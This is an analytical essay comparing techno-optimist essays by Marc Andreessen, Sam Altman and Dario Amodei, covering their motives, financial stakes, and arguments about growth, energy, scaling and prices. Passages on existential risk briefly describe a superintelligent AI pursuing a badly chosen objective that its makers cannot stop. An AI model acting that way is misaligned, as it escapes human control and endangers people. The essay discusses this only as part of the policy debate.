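# Techno-optimist essays by AI-industry leaders: Andreessen, Altman and Amodei compared

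## The three authors and their essays

Three leaders of the American AI industry have each published an essay on how much good artificial intelligence could do. The investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* the following month. All three think AI can bring abundance, a state in which most goods, services and cures are so cheap that scarcity no longer limits people's lives. Their outlook is called techno-optimism, the view that technological progress is the main cause of human well-being and that people should push it forward.

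Andreessen published his essay of about 5,200 words on his firm's website on October 16, 2023. Altman posted his, which is about 1,100 words long, on his personal site on September 23, 2024. Amodei published his on his own personal site in October 2024. At about 14,000 words, it is nearly three times as long as Andreessen's and about thirteen times as long as Altman's.

Andreessen called his text a manifesto, Amodei calls his an essay, and Altman gave his no label. Two days after Altman's piece appeared, Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) introduced it as a manifesto and discussed it alongside Andreessen's.

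### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do most intellectual work at human level. Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI defines its mission in terms of AGI, promising in *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". But the essays hardly mention AGI. Altman writes instead about superintelligence, and Andreessen about intelligence in general. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei mentions AGI mainly to reject the term as imprecise and loaded with "sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI", which he defines by a list of abilities.

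Scaling is the practice of improving AI models predictably by using more computing power and data. Altman credits scaling, together with the growing resources companies put into it, for nearly everything the field has achieved. If better models come from more computing power, the leading models will keep needing bigger, faster and more expensive supercomputers, as Lockwood points out in notes on *The Intelligence Age*. Money keeps coming up in accounts of these essays because a company that relies on scaling has to raise capital repeatedly and persuade investors that the next, more expensive model will be worth it.

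Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the debate about AI, the term usually refers to the risk from a superintelligent system that its makers cannot control.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. It began online, and the earliest known reference to it is a May 2022 newsletter by four writers who went by their Twitter handles, including @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. In December 2023, @BasedBeffJezos was revealed to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name combines those of two older movements, accelerationism and effective altruism. Accelerationism owes most to the British philosopher Nick Land, who sees capitalism as a force that will remake society if it is intensified. Effective altruism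 uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good, and many of its followers prioritize existential risk from AI. Followers of e/acc generally consider that risk negligible and argue that, even if it were not, free markets would handle it better than regulators. They call people who disagree "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

Of the three authors, only Andreessen is close to this movement. He added "e/acc" to his social media profile, and the two handles above are first on the list of "patron saints" at the end of his manifesto. He does not use the movement's full name in the manifesto, but he does declare a belief in "accelerationism".

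### Marc Andreessen and Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen made his name as a programmer. In 1993 he co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and then founded Netscape, which produced the first commercial one. In 2009 he started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. People usually write the firm's name as a16z, because there are sixteen letters between the A and the z.

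A venture capital firm collects money from investors, buys stakes in young companies and keeps part of the gain when those stakes rise in value. a16z invests widely across technology, with a heavy commitment to cryptocurrency. It therefore does well when technology companies grow quickly, and rules that slow them down can cost it money. The manifesto does not mention the firm's investments, but a16z links to a list of them in a legal notice below the text. The notice also states that posts on the site express the views of individual staff and "are not directed to any investors or potential investors". This standard language protects the firm against securities claims and is little evidence of why Andreessen wrote the manifesto.

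Andreessen presents his essay as a response to the public having heard too much bad news. "We are being lied to," he writes near the start, and after listing what people blame on technology, he says he has come "to bring the good news". Five days later, in *Why It’s Time to Be A Techno-Optimist*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) described the aim more calmly, as a challenge to the "pessimistic narrative surrounding technology".

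The narrative he had in mind was in large part about AI. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had started a public argument over whether such systems were dangerous and whether governments should regulate them. Andreessen contributed "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023, in which he accused critics of unregulated AI of spreading a moral panic and likened those who wanted rules because of existential risk to a cult. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) presented the manifesto as the sequel to that piece. The text supports this reading. Andreessen lists names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology, starting with "existential risk" and later including "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". AI takes up only part of the manifesto, which also deals at length with markets, energy and population.

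Others have inferred further motives for the post. The technology news site VentureBeat read it as a rebuke to people worried about rapid technological change, a reading Andreessen is unlikely to dispute. Another explanation is political. He had long supported the Democratic Party, but by late 2023 he was disillusioned with the Biden administration, which was pursuing antitrust cases against technology companies and tighter regulation of cryptocurrency, and had proposed a minimum income tax on billionaires. Andreessen gives none of these as a motive. He calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", but he also lists statism, central planning and regulatory capture among its enemies, which makes it hard to separate from politics.

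### Sam Altman and OpenAI

Altman does not say why he wrote *The Intelligence Age*, but its main apparent purpose is to call for more infrastructure. He warns that without enough chips and energy, AI will be a scarce resource that "wars get fought over" and will be "mostly a tool for rich people".

Within days, commentators offered their own explanations for the essay's timing. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, thought the timing was arguably the most interesting thing about the essay and listed several possible reasons for it: a coming breakthrough, the recent launch of OpenAI's o1 model, the funding round OpenAI was trying to close, the backlash a startup could expect for raising more than $6 billion, a wish to coin a term, or some free time after a busy few months. Axios focused on the funding, citing reports that OpenAI was about to raise around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150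 billion. It concluded that Altman had "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI could become.

The reports were nearly right. On October 2, nine days after the essay, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, including the new money. Part of the money was for more computing capacity, which Altman also calls for in the essay.

The dates make a link to fundraising plausible but do not prove one. The round was so close to completion that it probably did not depend on a short blog post. If fundraising did affect the timing, Siegler's idea of softening the public reception seems likelier than a pitch to the investors. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, also pointed out that Altman occasionally publishes such pieces when he perceives a major shift, citing "Moore's Law for Everything", a 2021 essay in which he predicted growing wealth and abundance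 from AI.

Although Altman leads OpenAI, he holds no direct shares in it. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports an interview from the autumn of 2026 in which he said that he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup program. He called not taking equity a mistake, because people found it so odd that it damaged their trust in him. Asked whether he does the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true" and described the job as the most interesting and most impactful in the world.

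He does own large stakes in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. After OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected closer scrutiny of the conflicts of interest these stakes could create. The fullest list comes from Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), an openly hostile article that calls OpenAI his private cash machine in its title and takes its findings from the Wall Street Journal. It reports that Altman has holdings in more than 80 companies, and that at least ten of those in which he invested heavily have struck deals with OpenAI or are negotiating them. It names the chip maker Cerebras, the longevity company Retro Biosciences and the nuclear fusion company Helion, in which he invested $375 million in 2021 and held a share worth at least $4.1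 billion by June 2026.

The exact values should be treated with some caution, but the pattern is relevant to the essay. Altman had backed chips and fusion years before September 2024, when he wrote that the road to the Intelligence Age "is paved with compute, energy, and human will". He stood to gain from two of the three even without OpenAI shares. OpenAI's need for capital has grown far beyond the 2024 round. The $665 billion in Chang's title refers to spending commitments, which according to Wallstreetcn cover chips, energy and data centers. Even so, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he ruled out a listing for that year and gave the work still to be done on safety as a reason.

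### Dario Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei came to AI from the natural sciences. According to *Dario Amodei’s Vision*, a legal technology blog post by the e-Discovery Team, he earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school and later became vice president of research at OpenAI. In January 2021, he and six others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and researches the risks of AI.

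Amodei is the only one of the three who explains at length why he wrote his essay. He says people take him for a pessimist or a "doomer" because he and his company talk so much about risk, and he wants to correct them. He sees the risks as the only obstacle to a very good future for humanity, and he thinks fear alone will not move people to deal with them.

Amodei also explains why he had said so little about the benefits before. He expected market forces to deliver many of them anyway, while deliberate effort could change how likely the dangers were. He disliked the way some AI leaders cast themselves as prophets, and thought the science-fiction tone of such talk put most people off. He adds that AI companies can look like propagandists when they praise AI, and that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", traders' slang for recommending what you already own.

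Outsiders mostly accepted this account. The e-Discovery Team described Amodei as a scientist previously known for a cautious, even gloomy outlook, and as "not a salesman like Sam Altman". That contrast is too kind, because Amodei sells the same sort of product as Altman and his company depends on outside capital in the same way. Any suspicion of a chief executive who predicts wonders from AI therefore applies to him too, even though it helps that he raised the problem himself.

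Anthropic applied for a stock market listing in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of spending on computing power. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, highlighted $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

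Amodei's stake in Anthropic is on public record, unlike Andreessen's gains from a16z's funds. Using the same filing, Lichtenberg (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that Amodei held about 240.6 million shares, or some 1.4% of the company. They were worth $14.2 billion at the price investors had paid that spring, and would be worth about twice as much at the $2 trillion valuation Wall Street was discussing. The shares were worth far less when the essay came out in October 2024, but Amodei already owned part of a company whose value depended on the kind of future he was describing. He and his six co-founders have promised to give most of the money away.

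## Andreessen's case for growth, markets and acceleration

Andreessen builds his manifesto on economic growth and turns to AI only after making a general case for technology and markets. He argues that a society that stops growing starts fighting over what it already has and eventually decays. In his view, growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking, and natural resources have physical and political limits, so he concludes that only technology, meaning new knowledge and new tools, can sustain growth indefinitely.

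Economists would accept most of this. They would add capital, such as machines and buildings, but its omission barely weakens his argument. In the growth model Robert Solow published in 1956, each extra machine of the same kind adds less than the one before, so only better technology can keep raising output per person. A bigger difficulty is that technology comes from people, as Andreessen himself accepts. Following the economist Julian Simon, he calls people "the ultimate resource" because more people have more ideas. A shrinking society should then eventually run short of ideas as well. AI could prevent that shortage, since it would add problem-solvers without adding people.

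Andreessen also argues that inventors need free markets to find out what is worth inventing. He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy needs is spread among millions of people and that no planner could collect it. Hayek's example, from a 1945 essay, was tin. If a mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without having to know why. Andreessen stresses that the high price then attracts entrepreneurs, who profit by finding a cheaper way to supply the good, and the price comes down again. This process doesn't require anyone to be kind, but Andreessen does not reject the welfare state, and says that the wealth markets create pays for it.

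Hayek also had a less egalitarian side. *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), a Crooked Timber blog post about Silicon Valley's beliefs, points to his suggestion that rich elites will and should guide the progress of an apparently decentralized system. That describes venture capital rather well, since a few investors, including Andreessen, decide which founders get money.

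### The techno-capital machine

Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the techno-capital machine. A new technology lowers the price of some good, and buyers spend the money they save on other things. Entrepreneurs compete to supply those things, and their best ideas combine into further technology, which lowers prices again. He thinks this spiral has been running for hundreds of years and does not have to stop.

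Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land but leaves out Land's conclusion. In the 1990s, Land described technology and capital as a process that escapes human control and has no lasting need for humans. Andreessen says that the machine "works for us" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". He does not argue for this, though his account of markets, in which companies profit only by selling people what they want, suggests a reason. This incentive protects people only as long as they have money to spend, which for most depends on someone paying for their work.

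Andreessen also wants people to speed up technological progress. He cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which holds that technological advances build on one another and so come ever faster. He then defines accelerationism as the deliberate propulsion of technology "to ensure the fulfillment" of this law. But if the law depends on people's efforts to fulfill it, it is closer to a goal. A charitable reading is that progress accelerates by itself unless governments or public opinion stop it, so accelerationism mostly means removing obstacles. His views on energy show that he sometimes wants more than that.

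### Intelligence, energy and falling prices

Andreessen treats intelligence and energy as the machine's two basic resources. He wants to place them in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He leaves the mechanism mostly unstated, but it is easy to infer. AI runs on electricity, so cheaper power makes AI cheaper. Better AI can then help engineers design reactors and run power grids, which makes energy cheaper. Making any physical object takes intelligence and energy. If both become "too cheap to meter", he expects all physical goods to become as cheap as pencils.

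Andreessen chose the pencil because it is hard to make, yet so cheap that nobody minds if a friend fails to return one. Free-market writers have long used the same example. In *I, Pencil* (1958), Leonard Read argued that no single person knows how to make a pencil, since the wood, graphite, rubber and metal come from strangers who coordinate only through prices. The example therefore illustrates both halves of Andreessen's case, the fall in prices and Hayek's idea that knowledge is scattered among many people.

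Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices. He argues that a price cut is the same as a raise for everyone who buys the product. If a household spends a fifth of its income on energy and the price halves, it can buy the same amount and have a tenth of its income left over. He wants as many prices as possible to fall effectively to zero. He also expects cheap goods to make rich and poor more alike as consumers, and quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as everyone else. Land is the obvious exception, because no amount of intelligence or energy can produce more of it in the middle of a city.

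Andreessen would first raise everyone in the world to "the energy consumption level we have" and then multiply that by 1,000. He thinks abundance would allow a population of 50 billion or more, about six times today's, and eventually the settlement of other planets.

Meeting the energy target on Earth would make the planet unlivable, however clean the power plants were. Americans use energy at an average rate of roughly 9.5 kilowatts each. If 8 billion people did the same, the total would be about 76 terawatts, and a thousandfold increase would bring that to 76,000 terawatts. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so people would be adding more than half as much heat again. With 50 billion people, the added heat would be several times the heat from the sun. Andreessen may well intend the target as a provocation, but he gives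 it just before saying that energy use can grow without harming nature.

To support that claim, he states that US carbon emissions per person "are lower now than they were 100 years ago, even without nuclear power". The comparison is roughly right. Estimates based on old fuel records put emissions in the early 1920s, when Americans burned coal for nearly everything, at around 16 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person. In 2022 the figure was about 15. The difference is small and could disappear if the count included emissions from making imported goods. Total emissions, which are what affect the climate, have nearly tripled because the population has tripled. The phrase "even without nuclear power" is wrong as written, because nuclear plants supply almost a fifth of American electricity. He probably means without the many more plants the country could have built.

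Andreessen sees nuclear fission as the "silver bullet" for clean energy, with fusion to follow. He praises a plan, which he attributes to President Nixon in 1973, to build 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. This seems inconsistent with his view that central planning is "doomed to fail". He could answer that private companies would build the plants if regulators let them, but a president who sets a number and a deadline is still doing some planning.

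### Why he denies being a utopian

Andreessen says that techno-optimists are not utopians. He places them within what the economist Thomas Sowell called the constrained vision, in which people are permanently flawed and society relies on institutions that work despite those flaws. The opposite, unconstrained vision is that reason and expertise can remake society and the people in it. For Andreessen, being constrained means taking people as they are, testing ideas in practice and letting individuals choose. He adds that change happens at the margin, but that many small changes can add up to a large one.

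His defense of markets fits this description, since markets do not depend on good intentions. Other parts of the manifesto fit it badly. Sowell's constrained thinkers expect trade-offs and distrust solutions, whereas Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem. Right after denying that he is a utopian, he 
calls for people to transform themselves "deliberately and systematically" into those who can advance technology, in a section titled "Becoming Technological Supermen", rather than taking people as they are. Andreessen therefore has a constrained view of how progress happens, but sees almost no limit to how far it can go.

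Andreessen calls techno-optimism a "material" philosophy because it concerns the means of life and leaves the ends open. In his view, technology and markets supply plenty, and people then decide for themselves about religion, politics and how to live. He grants that machines take some choices away from people, but thinks the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for it. He notes that some techno-optimists are on the left and some on the right. His distinction between material and political philosophy holds for goals such as cheap energy, on which people of different parties can agree, but not for means such as free markets and light regulation.

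Andreessen says the enemies he lists are bad ideas, not bad people, and he names no living opponent. They include stagnation, degrowth, depopulation and the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they have good reason to think it safe. But he also criticizes people. He lists "the ivory tower", whose experts he calls delusional and unaccountable, and he attributes his opponents' views to resentment.

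The list also includes monopolies and cartels, although Andreessen writes earlier that markets "prevent monopolies and cartels". The two statements are compatible if monopolies last only when governments protect them, and he does list regulatory capture (companies gaining control of the agencies that oversee them) in the same line. But he never defends that assumption, which matters particularly for AI because the cost of training a leading model keeps most competitors out even without government protection.

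The last enemy Andreessen names is Friedrich Nietzsche's Last Man, who wants comfort, takes no risks and is the same as everyone else. Andreessen does not discuss whether abundance might produce such people, though a world in which everything costs as little as a pencil and everyone drinks the same Coke could suit them well.

### "Why AI Will Save the World"

The manifesto contains little detailed argument about AI because Andreessen had supplied it four months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He told the podcaster Ben Thompson that he wrote that essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The essay starts from the claim that intelligence improves almost every outcome in life and that AI will give everybody more of it. He predicts that every child will have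 an infinitely patient tutor, and that every scientist, doctor and political leader will have a capable assistant. He then answers five common fears and adds a sixth of his own.

| Risk | Andreessen's answer |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. Evolution never gave it a drive to survive, so it does not want anything. |
| AI ruins society with harmful output | Every society bans some content, but such restrictions always spread, and a small elite would end up deciding what AI may say. |
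| AI takes all the jobs | There is no fixed amount of work. Lower prices leave people with money to spend on other things, which creates new jobs. |
| AI causes crippling inequality | The owners of a technology earn most by selling it to everyone. Inequality comes from sectors that resist technology, such as housing, education and health care. |
| AI helps bad people do bad things | This is true. Governments should enforce existing laws and use AI for defense. |
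| China achieves global dominance in AI | This is the greatest risk. The West should develop AI as fast as it can. |

His answer on extinction is the weakest of these. Most of the people he is answering worry that a capable system will pursue a badly chosen objective in ways its makers cannot stop, which could happen without AI coming alive or turning hateful. Andreessen has a better point when he asks what evidence would show the fear to be wrong and how anyone would know that the danger was near. He thinks those who hold the fear have mostly failed to answer.

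Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, notes that Andreessen changes his description of AI to suit his argument. He calls the AI tutor "infinitely compassionate", but when he discusses danger, he describes AI as a machine no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Andreessen could reply that a program can behave patiently without feeling anything, but by the same reasoning it could behave dangerously without wanting anything. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) raises a more practical objection, that he does not explain why the tutor should come before clean water and food for the millions of children who lack them.

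Andreessen also has a theory of why people call for regulation, borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle, who coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Many American Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same bans because they sold illegal alcohol. In the AI debate, Andreessen's Baptists are the people who sincerely believe the technology is dangerous. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reform of 2010, after which the largest American banks grew even larger.

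Altman was an obvious candidate for the second group. Three weeks before the essay appeared, he had asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI models. The theory identifies a real danger, since established companies often benefit from rules that small ones cannot afford to follow. But a rule is not necessarily bad because its supporters would benefit from it, as Andreessen concedes when he goes on to discuss the arguments themselves.

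Andreessen applies the theory unevenly. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. Jacobs followed one of his links for people "paid to attack AI" and found a Stanford project that reported benefits as well as dangers. Jacobs also complains that Andreessen never examines his own motives, though he stands to grow richer if AI succeeds. That complaint is mostly fair, since Andreessen mentions at the end that his firm backs AI engineers but does not treat this as a reason to discount what he says.

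Andreessen closes the essay by proposing that large companies and startups build AI as fast as they can, without government protection from competitors, and that open-source AI face no regulatory barriers. He wants governments to work with companies on defenses against misuse. To beat China, he wants business, science and government to act "in concert", which seems to conflict with Hayek's objection to central direction.

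In June, Andreessen made his one large concession, agreeing that AI would help criminals and terrorists. His October manifesto omits this danger and lists "risk management" among the names of the campaign against technology.

### Statements since the manifesto

Andreessen soon became involved in politics, despite his claim to stand apart from it. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, July 2024) named bad government policy as the main threat to technology startups and called American technological supremacy "a first class political issue". After Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, Andreessen spent about half his time advising him at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida residence, according to an interviewer at the Hoover Institution. By June 2026 he was a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, published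 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Andreessen has grown more confident about AI. In a January 2026 interview covered by Longport, a brokerage's news service, he ranked it above the internet and alongside electricity. He said the cost of using AI was falling faster than Moore's Law, the long-running trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and he expected this to raise demand by more than people foresaw. In the manifesto he had hoped for cheap intelligence, and now he described it as a fact. That spring he went further, saying on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI had already reached AGI. Hale (2026) quotes his words, "We crossed that about 3 months ago", and uses them as its title.

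The largest change is in why Andreessen says AI is needed. The manifesto presented AI as a way to help humanity grow to 50 billion people, but in a podcast interview with Lenny Rachitsky, *The real AI boom hasn't even started yet*, Andreessen (2026) presented it as a way to make up for low birth rates. He said that US productivity growth in his lifetime had run at about half its pace between 1940 and 1970, and a third of its pace between 1870 and 1940. He also said that birth rates are so low that many countries will lose population over the next century. He concluded that AI and robots are arriving just when the economy needs them, and that the remaining workers will be "at a premium, not at a discount".

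The timing fits less well than Andreessen suggests. He expects populations to fall over about a hundred years, but he also says AI went from writing sonnets to outperforming top programmers in three years. If AI can do most jobs long before workers become scarce, a smaller population in 2100 will not protect wages in 2030. For the shorter term, he also argues that AI replaces individual tasks first, and that jobs change more slowly than the tasks within them.

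Slow productivity growth is also a problem for the manifesto. If the techno-capital machine has been spiraling upward for centuries, productivity growth should not have halved during the decades that produced the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. Andreessen argues that institutions hold back growth. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a June 2026 discussion of why AI's largest effects were still to come, he blamed much of the delay on regulation, policy choices and a lack of infrastructure. This is plausible for housing, health care and nuclear power, where rules do hold back supply. It is less convincing for the economy as a whole, because software faced few such rules for most of that period and spread into nearly every business, yet measured productivity still grew slowly.

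## Altman's case that larger models bring prosperity

Altman's argument relies much less on markets than Andreessen's does. *The Intelligence Age* argues that with more computing power, larger AI models solve harder problems, and the solutions make everyone richer. The essay contains almost no numbers, but Altman gives some in earlier and later essays.

### The steps of the argument

Altman starts by arguing that people today can do so much more than their ancestors because each generation inherits the knowledge, tools and institutions that earlier ones built, not because of genes. He calls this inheritance the "scaffolding of human progress". In that sense, he argues, society is already more intelligent than anyone in it, and AI will help people add parts to the scaffolding that they could not have worked out alone. The comparison makes AI seem like a continuation of earlier progress. It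 fits superintelligence less well, because people designed every earlier part of the scaffolding and at least some of them understood it.

Altman expects AI to become that capable because of deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI. Deep learning trains a large network of adjustable numbers on examples, so programmers do not have to write the rules themselves. Altman says it can learn "any distribution of data", or more exactly the rules that produce the data. A model that has learned how English sentences work can write new ones, and scaling makes it better at this.

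Researchers have confirmed this pattern most firmly for one narrow measure, how well a model predicts data it has not seen. Altman extends it to how well AI helps people with hard problems, for which nobody has an equally precise law. He admits that many details are unsettled but thinks it "a mistake to get distracted by any particular challenge". He is expressing confidence more than making an argument, though AI's later progress in mathematics lends him some support.

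Altman expects AI models to become personal assistants first, and later to help design their successors and speed up all of science. In his view, intelligence then supplies good ideas, and abundant energy lets people carry them out. He thinks everyone's life could become better than anyone's is now, though he grants that there are "plenty of miserable rich people".

The prosperity Altman predicts depends on cheap computing power. He does not think AI will benefit everyone automatically, and he warns of wars and of AI becoming "a tool for rich people." But he treats the danger as a shortage of computing power, which more chips and power plants would fix.

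Altman is more relaxed about jobs. He expects large changes in the labor market, mostly slower than people think, and is sure that people will find new things to do. Nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter, he writes, and a lamplighter who saw the modern world would find its prosperity unimaginable. This is true, but people today never had that job. The example is good evidence that later generations gain from automation, but it doesn't show what happened to the lamplighters.

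### The 2021 fund

Three years earlier, in *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) was more worried about who would gain. He predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labor toward zero. Goods would become cheap, but power would move from workers to the owners of capital, and without new policies "most people will end up worse off than they are today".

Altman's remedy was an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value into it in shares, and private landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment of dollars and shares. He preferred taxing companies in shares to taxing their profits because companies can disguise profits or move them abroad, and because citizens who own shares want the companies to do well. He included land because its supply is fixed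 and because much of its value comes from what other people build around it, an argument he took from the 19th-century economist Henry George.

Altman estimated that after ten years the fund would pay each adult about $13,500 a year. He began with $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land and assumed that both would double in a decade, to a total of $160 trillion. He then subtracted 15% because the tax would make these assets less attractive. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion raises $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults.

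The 15% figure is probably too low. Suppose a piece of land earns rent worth 5% of its price. The tax would take half of that rent, and a buyer who still wanted to earn 5% would pay a third less for the land. If share prices also fell by a third, the payment would be about $10,700. That is still a lot of money, and Altman regards cheaper land as one of the plan's benefits. He is more concerned that companies might pay out money to shareholders when they should be investing it. To soften the shock, he proposes charging the full rate only once the economy has grown by 50%.

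In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman does not mention the fund and instead offers cheap AI as the way to share the gains. Cheap AI can't replace the fund, because someone with free use of a brilliant model but no capital still has to pay rent. In February 2025, Altman predicted that the price of land might rise dramatically while most goods became cheaper.

### Three observations, with numbers

That prediction comes from *Three Observations*, in which Altman (2025) set out the economics behind his case. His observations are these:

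1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and people use much more of it as a result.
3. When intelligence rises in equal steps, its value to society rises super-exponentially.

Because intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the cost by the same factor. If each gain takes ten times the resources, the successors to a $100 million model cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, and each improves on the last by the same amount. Altman's case for continuing to spend rests on his third observation, that value grows even faster than cost. Without it, the rising cost would be a reason to stop fairly soon.

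The table below shows how fast value has to grow. Cost and value both start at 1. In the last column, value grows super-exponentially, multiplying by 2 in the first step, 4 in the second, 8 in the third, and so on.

| Steps up in intelligence | Cost | Value if each step adds 1 | Value if each step doubles it | Value if the multiplier itself doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
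| 2 | 100 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 7 | 64 | 2,097,152 |

Ordinary exponential growth in value overtakes cost only if each step multiplies value by more than ten. Super-exponential growth always overtakes cost eventually, because its multiplier keeps rising. But in this example the models are worth less than they cost for the first five steps and pay off only at the sixth, when the cost has risen a millionfold. Altman concludes that he sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". The shape of the curve alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it also depends on where the industry is on the curve now, which Altman does not specify.

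Altman also offers no data for the claim about value. He asks readers to imagine a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience could do in a couple of days, then a million such agents in every field. This shows that AI could be worth a great deal, but the value comes from the number of agents, and each one costs money to run. A better argument starts from reliability. An agent that gets each step of a job right 90% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake about once in 200 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds about 60% of the time. A modest improvement can therefore make a useless product valuable, although this happens once per kind of job and doesn't guarantee ever-faster growth.

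Sales have since given Altman better evidence. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, by 龙, reports a 2026 podcast interview in which he said that in early 2025 OpenAI worried most about whether revenue would keep up with its purchases of computing power. It branched out into consumer apps and media partly so that its chips would not sit idle. In hindsight he found this absurd, because revenue across the industry grew more steeply than anyone expected. So at about the time Altman published his third observation, OpenAI was hedging against the possibility that it was wrong. The revenue shows that customers value the models highly, but it cannot establish that value rises super-exponentially.

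### How fast the price falls

Altman compares his figure of a tenfold yearly fall in AI prices with Moore's law, which he puts at a doubling every 18 months. Moore's law is therefore a factor of about 1.6 a year, and one year of AI progress at his rate equals roughly five years of it. Over five years, Moore's law gives about a 10-fold improvement and Altman's rate gives a 100,000-fold one. In July 2025 he told an audience that OpenAI had already reached the larger figure, cutting the cost of each unit of intelligence by more than ten times a year for five years (Fortune, 2025).

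Altman says the price per token, the fragment of text by which AI companies charge, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is a yearly fall of 73-fold if the period was 14 months, or 28-fold if it was 18, and both are well above his rule. But the example looks like a slip. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at its launch and $5 for GPT-4o, which is a sixfold drop. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from July 2024 that cost 1/200 as much as GPT-4 for input and 1/100 as much for output. Even if the figure were right, one well-chosen pair of models would be weak support for a general rate.

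Falling prices help customers more reliably than they help OpenAI. If the price drops tenfold, OpenAI's revenue stays level only if customers use ten times as much AI. Rivals also benefit from waiting. If training costs fell as quickly as the cost of use, a company could build for $1 billion what a competitor built for $10 billion a year earlier. Altman is not very worried about cheap imitators. In the interview 龙 reported, he said a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue from running the models would pay for training them.

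### Robots, gigawatts and a two-step plan

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published four months after *Three Observations*, Altman gave dates for the advances he expected. The singularity is the point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer predict what follows. The title reflects his hope that it will arrive gradually, with each wonder soon becoming routine. He wrote that agents capable of "real cognitive work" had arrived in 2025, that systems able to find "novel insights" would likely follow in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

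Altman argues that AI progress reinforces itself, because AI speeds up AI research and the money it earns pays for more data centers. If people build the first million humanoid robots, those robots could run mines, trucks and factories and build more robots, chip plants and data centers. The cost of intelligence should then fall to near the cost of the electricity it uses. Altman says an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy enough electricity for about 29,000 queries, though an agent that works for hours uses far more than a single query.

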